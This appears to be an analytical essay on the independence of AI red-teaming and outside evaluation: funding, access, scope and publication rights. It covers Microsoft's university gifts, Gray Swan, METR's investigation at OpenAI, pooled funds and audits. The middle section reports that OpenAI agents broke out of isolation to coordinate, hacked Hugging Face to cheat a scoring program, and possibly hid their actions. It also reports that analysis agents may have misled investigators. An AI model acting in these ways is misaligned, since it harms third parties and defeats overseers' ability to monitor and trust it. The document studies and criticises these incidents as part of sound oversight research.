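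People also have to decide what counts as harm. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red-teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. The paper also raises concerns about how testers will develop their skills. If programs take over the easy attacks, beginners lose the work they would have learned from, and the pool of experts may shrink further. Practice sites can replace some of that experience if someone pays to keep them running.

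An organiser could run an automated attacker first and pay people only for flaws it missed. This would discourage contestants from rewording one idea hundreds of times, which a program can do more cheaply. It would also leave more money for testing unfamiliar languages, long conversations and harms nobody has listed. Programs could also rerun old attacks after every update and record each failure, useful work that earns people almost no credit.

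## Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

Much of the money for practice sites, prizes and human judges comes from the companies whose models red-teamers attack. Those companies also control access to unreleased models and often decide what testers may publish. A tester can be independent in one of these respects and dependent in the others, so the label "independent" on a report is not very informative.

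### Five questions about independence

It helps to ask who paid for the work, who granted access to the model, who decided what the testers could look for, who may publish the results, and who can end the arrangement. The table gives typical answers for five kinds of tester, though contracts differ.

| Tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who can end it |
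|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer |
| Sponsored contest | Sponsors, often developers | Developers | Host, with its partners | Host, within agreed limits | Host or sponsors |
| University lab with a gift | University, grants and donor | Nobody; the lab uses what customers can buy | Lab | Lab | Donor can stop giving, but the lab can continue |
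| Charity-funded evaluator | Donors | Developer | Both, by negotiation | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions | Developer or donors |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | Institute, sometimes by agreement | Institute or its ministers | Government; developer can refuse access |

The power to end an arrangement affects the other four answers. A contractor promised free choice of methods in writing may still hesitate to upset a client who can hire someone else next year. Evaluators who take no fees can face the same pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that developers take part in most assessments voluntarily. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to soften its findings on the current one.

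Most evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the nonprofit METR has 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, has about 15 to 20. If one leading developer stopped cooperating, either organisation would lose much of what it studies.

### Microsoft's gifts to universities

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026, does well on two of the five questions. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. An unrestricted gift is not tied to a particular project, and Microsoft says it does not want to steer the research towards its products or set deliverables. The labs should therefore be free to choose their subjects and publish what they find, including about Microsoft.

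Two labs have reported the amount. NYU (2026) announced that its Alignment Research Group had received $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a lab at the University of Washington. If every lab received that much, Microsoft spent $450,000. A gift of $25,000 covers only part of one American researcher's annual salary, so it pays for little research. Microsoft's influence is also limited, because a lab can afford to lose a gift of that size, though a lab that hopes for a second one still has some reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

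Researchers can also have ties to a company through past work there. Pistorius reports that Tseng had just completed a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. Such moves are common in a small field and do not show bias, but readers should know about them even when the funding has no conditions.

In the second part of the alliance, outside specialists join Microsoft's own red-teaming of particular languages, regions or kinds of attack. Microsoft did not announce how it would pay these specialists or what they could publish. A professor who accepted a gift and then joined a test would move from the third row of the table to something like the first, so a report from a member of the alliance should make clear which role its writer had.

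### Testers who judge their own customers

Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers and publishes rankings that include developers' models. A developer whose model does badly could stop buying from Gray Swan or keep its next model out of the contest. Hiding the models' names keeps participants from favouring a company, but Gray Swan, as host, knows them and helps choose the scenarios, the threshold for success and what to publish.

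None of this shows that Gray Swan has favoured a customer, and its use of government experts as referees gives some protection. The company could add more by listing its customers and their shares of its income beside each ranking. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and 11 to keep each below 10%. So few companies build leading models that a specialist tester would struggle to meet either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with other kinds of business.

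A detailed disclosure, such as the conflict-of-interest statement in *AI Security Priorities*, helps readers decide which claims to doubt. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them own shares in it. The statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, including specifications for red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper's chapter on agents recommends work close to what the start-up sells.

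With this information, a reader can be more sceptical of the high ranking for red-teaming specifications without dismissing the whole paper. RAND, which managed the review, also gave the statement to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations. It asked them whether the method favoured the authors' businesses and whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

The paper justifies this step by citing research which found that reviewers examine work more closely when they know about a conflict. But in a randomised trial at an American journal of emergency medicine, published in 2019, reviewers who received the authors' disclosures gave papers much the same scores as reviewers who did not. RAND's specific questions may work better than simple disclosure, but the statement is most useful to readers who apply it themselves.

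### What developers are willing to show outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies use outside testers for three purposes. In confirmation, the testers check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining how it reached its conclusions. In robustness testing, they apply their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise the company lacks, such as a biologist's knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

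Red-teaming falls mainly under robustness, where the forum wants outsiders to choose their own methods. But the developer still decides whether and when to invite them, and how deeply they may look. The forum also accepts that a company's own staff can do some of this open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams that run its internal assessments.

The forum gives several reasons for confidentiality. Training data and model weights are valuable intellectual property. A detailed description of a safeguard could help someone get past it. Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly without tools or computer systems that the company cannot share securely. The forum concludes that assessors should receive only the information they need.

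These are good reasons to protect some details, especially how a safeguard works. They are much weaker reasons to conceal who tested a model, for how long, and what the company put off limits, since an attacker gains little from knowing those things. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders sometimes cannot learn even the evaluators' names. The "minimum" is also hard to apply when the company sets it, because a tester may not know which document matters until they have read it.

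Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access under strict security, for example by reading sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could then see material that they may not publish. METR worked roughly this way at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked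 so that they could cheat it.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR valued this access at about $400,000, which is 16 times one of the known gifts in Microsoft's alliance. It could hardly have read so much material without this help.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators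 also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. METR had earlier called for broader investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to ask what motives drove such behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

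OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported a shorter period starting on 7 July, probably because almost all the transcripts METR read date from then or later. OpenAI explained the end date by saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, and METR's evidence supports this. That end date makes sense for an inquiry into the break-in, but agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems afterwards, so the investigators did not examine some of the most serious behaviour.

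Under the agreement, METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. To protect readers, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted a redaction. Other testers could easily copy this practice.

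METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this worry affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is direct evidence that a developer's goodwill can influence a report even when the developer pays no fee.

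The investigators named their reliance on AI agents as another serious limit. They had too much text to read in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents overlooked data and sometimes described misconduct too charitably, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose. METR made some checks by hand, and a second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful further check if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its control.

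Readers disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the web forum LessWrong, one critic argued that no other industry would use the word for a report that its subject could redact. Another commenter called the investigation limited but much better than an account from OpenAI alone. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that September about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

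ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government paper, sets a more precise standard by asking evaluators to publish enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. METR's report meets the first requirement unusually well, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test because the company holds the transcripts and has shut down the main model.

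OpenAI's own account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, describes METR and Redwood's work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's analysis. But METR did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, so METR has not endorsed the full account.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About five weeks after METR's report appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called the matter a breach of trust.

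The researchers gave a different account, reported in the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote that the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

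OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say exactly what the researchers had done. Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts without seeing the policies and the messages. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trustworthy evaluator, but it might also call unwelcome candour a leak. The story does not establish that METR's findings caused the dismissals.

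The dismissals could affect outside testing whichever account is right. METR found it helpful to talk with OpenAI's researchers, partly because the researchers could explain how the company had assembled the data. Employees who fear being fired for such conversations will probably share less. The three researchers warned in their letter that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

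A developer could reduce this fear by stating in writing, before a test begins, which employees may speak to the evaluator and what they may share. Someone outside the employees' line of management could decide doubtful cases. Employees would then have proof of what they were allowed to do, and the company would have a clear rule to enforce.

### Pooled funds and outside audits

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose to stop companies from paying their own assessors. Leading developers would each put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of red-teaming and good security. Assessors would move to a different company after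 a set period so that they did not become too attached to one.

The fund would mainly change who pays. It would also stop a single company from ending an assessor's contract after an unfavourable report, and it would have some control over scope because it would approve a list of testing methods. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access, but a fund cannot force a developer to provide it. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. The fund could enforce these only if the companies had accepted its authority or a law gave it some.

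The companies could still act together through the Frontier Model Forum. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that it start the fund, because it already brings the developers together and supports a smaller fund for AI safety. If contributions stayed voluntary, the developers could let the fund run down after a few embarrassing reports. A legal duty to contribute would prevent that, as would an endowment large enough to cover several years of work.

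Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. In January 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch and Brundage's complaint that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". AVERI works on standards for auditors and on policies that would give companies a reason to hire them, but it does not intend to carry out audits itself.

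*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with researchers from many organisations, deals most fully with access, scope and publication. It proposes that auditors see confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions. They would choose their own methods and could widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors and record its objections, but not dictate the conclusions. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR could negotiate over how to describe a redaction but could not overrule it.

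Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but don't recommend a single model. Insurers have a strong reason to want an accurate assessment because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurer funding works best for harms that lead to claims. An insurer would have little reason to pay to find out whether a chatbot gives prisoners stereotyped ethnic names, for example.

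Standard contracts alone would not stop a company from refusing the next audit. Brundage told Kahn that large customers, insurers or investors might insist on audits, and that laws or international agreements could require them. Any of these would make it harder for a developer to withdraw. The auditors would also need supervision, and the paper proposes a body that could inspect their work and take away their accreditation.

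AVERI has interests of its own. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes the kind of standards auditors would check. Employees of leading AI companies had also donated, though no executives had. Several people who co-wrote the audit proposal work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could gain work if companies adopted it. These interests are a reason to check the proposal's claims against evidence from other industries.

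Audits would also not replace red-teaming. An auditor follows a set process, and Brundage and colleagues accept that looser red-teaming is still essential for finding unexpected failures. However, red-teamers could use the same contract terms. A volunteer with an ordinary account would gain little from either proposal and benefit more from a safe harbour.

### Whether independence costs access

Refusing payment does not seem to have reduced METR's access. It read raw transcripts that few outsiders ever see, and OpenAI gave it more data each time it identified a gap. This suggests that a tester doesn't always have to give up some independence to get a close look at a model, though people who arrange outside tests sometimes assume otherwise.

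Testers may have to give up some freedom to publish in exchange for access. A university lab with a gift from Microsoft can publish whatever it likes, but the gift doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models. METR saw far more and accepted OpenAI's right to redact. Gray Swan got developers to take part in its 2025 contest, but let some keep their models anonymous. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the forum's reasons for confidentiality, since a company has more to fear from publication when the tester has seen more.

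Britain's AI Security Institute takes no money from developers and publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly refused to give it new models. No public evidence shows why. The companies may be penalising its independence, but commercial secrecy or politics could explain the refusals equally well. Critics of the American centre's ties to the White House point out that public money does not guarantee independence.

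A better test would follow many evaluators over several years and record whether those that published harsh findings got less access to the next model. Nobody has published such a study, and it would be difficult to do because most contracts are confidential. The trade between access and publication also depends on the developer's freedom to refuse access, which the European code of practice limits for companies that sign it.

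### Evidence that funding changes findings

The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse shows how badly this arrangement can go wrong, but not how often fees change auditors' findings. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards management, though they give no figures.

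A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year trial with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

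The trial resembles the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, which is a good reason to take their plan seriously. But the economists changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from the source of the money and how much from the repeat measurements. An AI fund that copied only the payment system might achieve less. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than the behaviour of a model that its developer keeps updating.

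The effect of funding on AI red-teaming is still an inference from other fields. No published study has compared what paid and unpaid testers find in the same model. METR's footnote is the closest thing to direct evidence, and it concerns the goodwill of a company that paid no fee. If a fund assigned assessors by lottery, the company's goodwill would have less influence over who got the next job.

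A developer and a fund could test directly whether the source of a red team's funding affects what it reports. Each would hire many teams, assigned by lottery, and every team would get the same model, access and time. Judges who did not know which team had written each report would then compare the number and severity of the distinct flaws. The test would need many teams because, with only one pair, a difference in skill could easily hide the effect of the funding or be mistaken for it.
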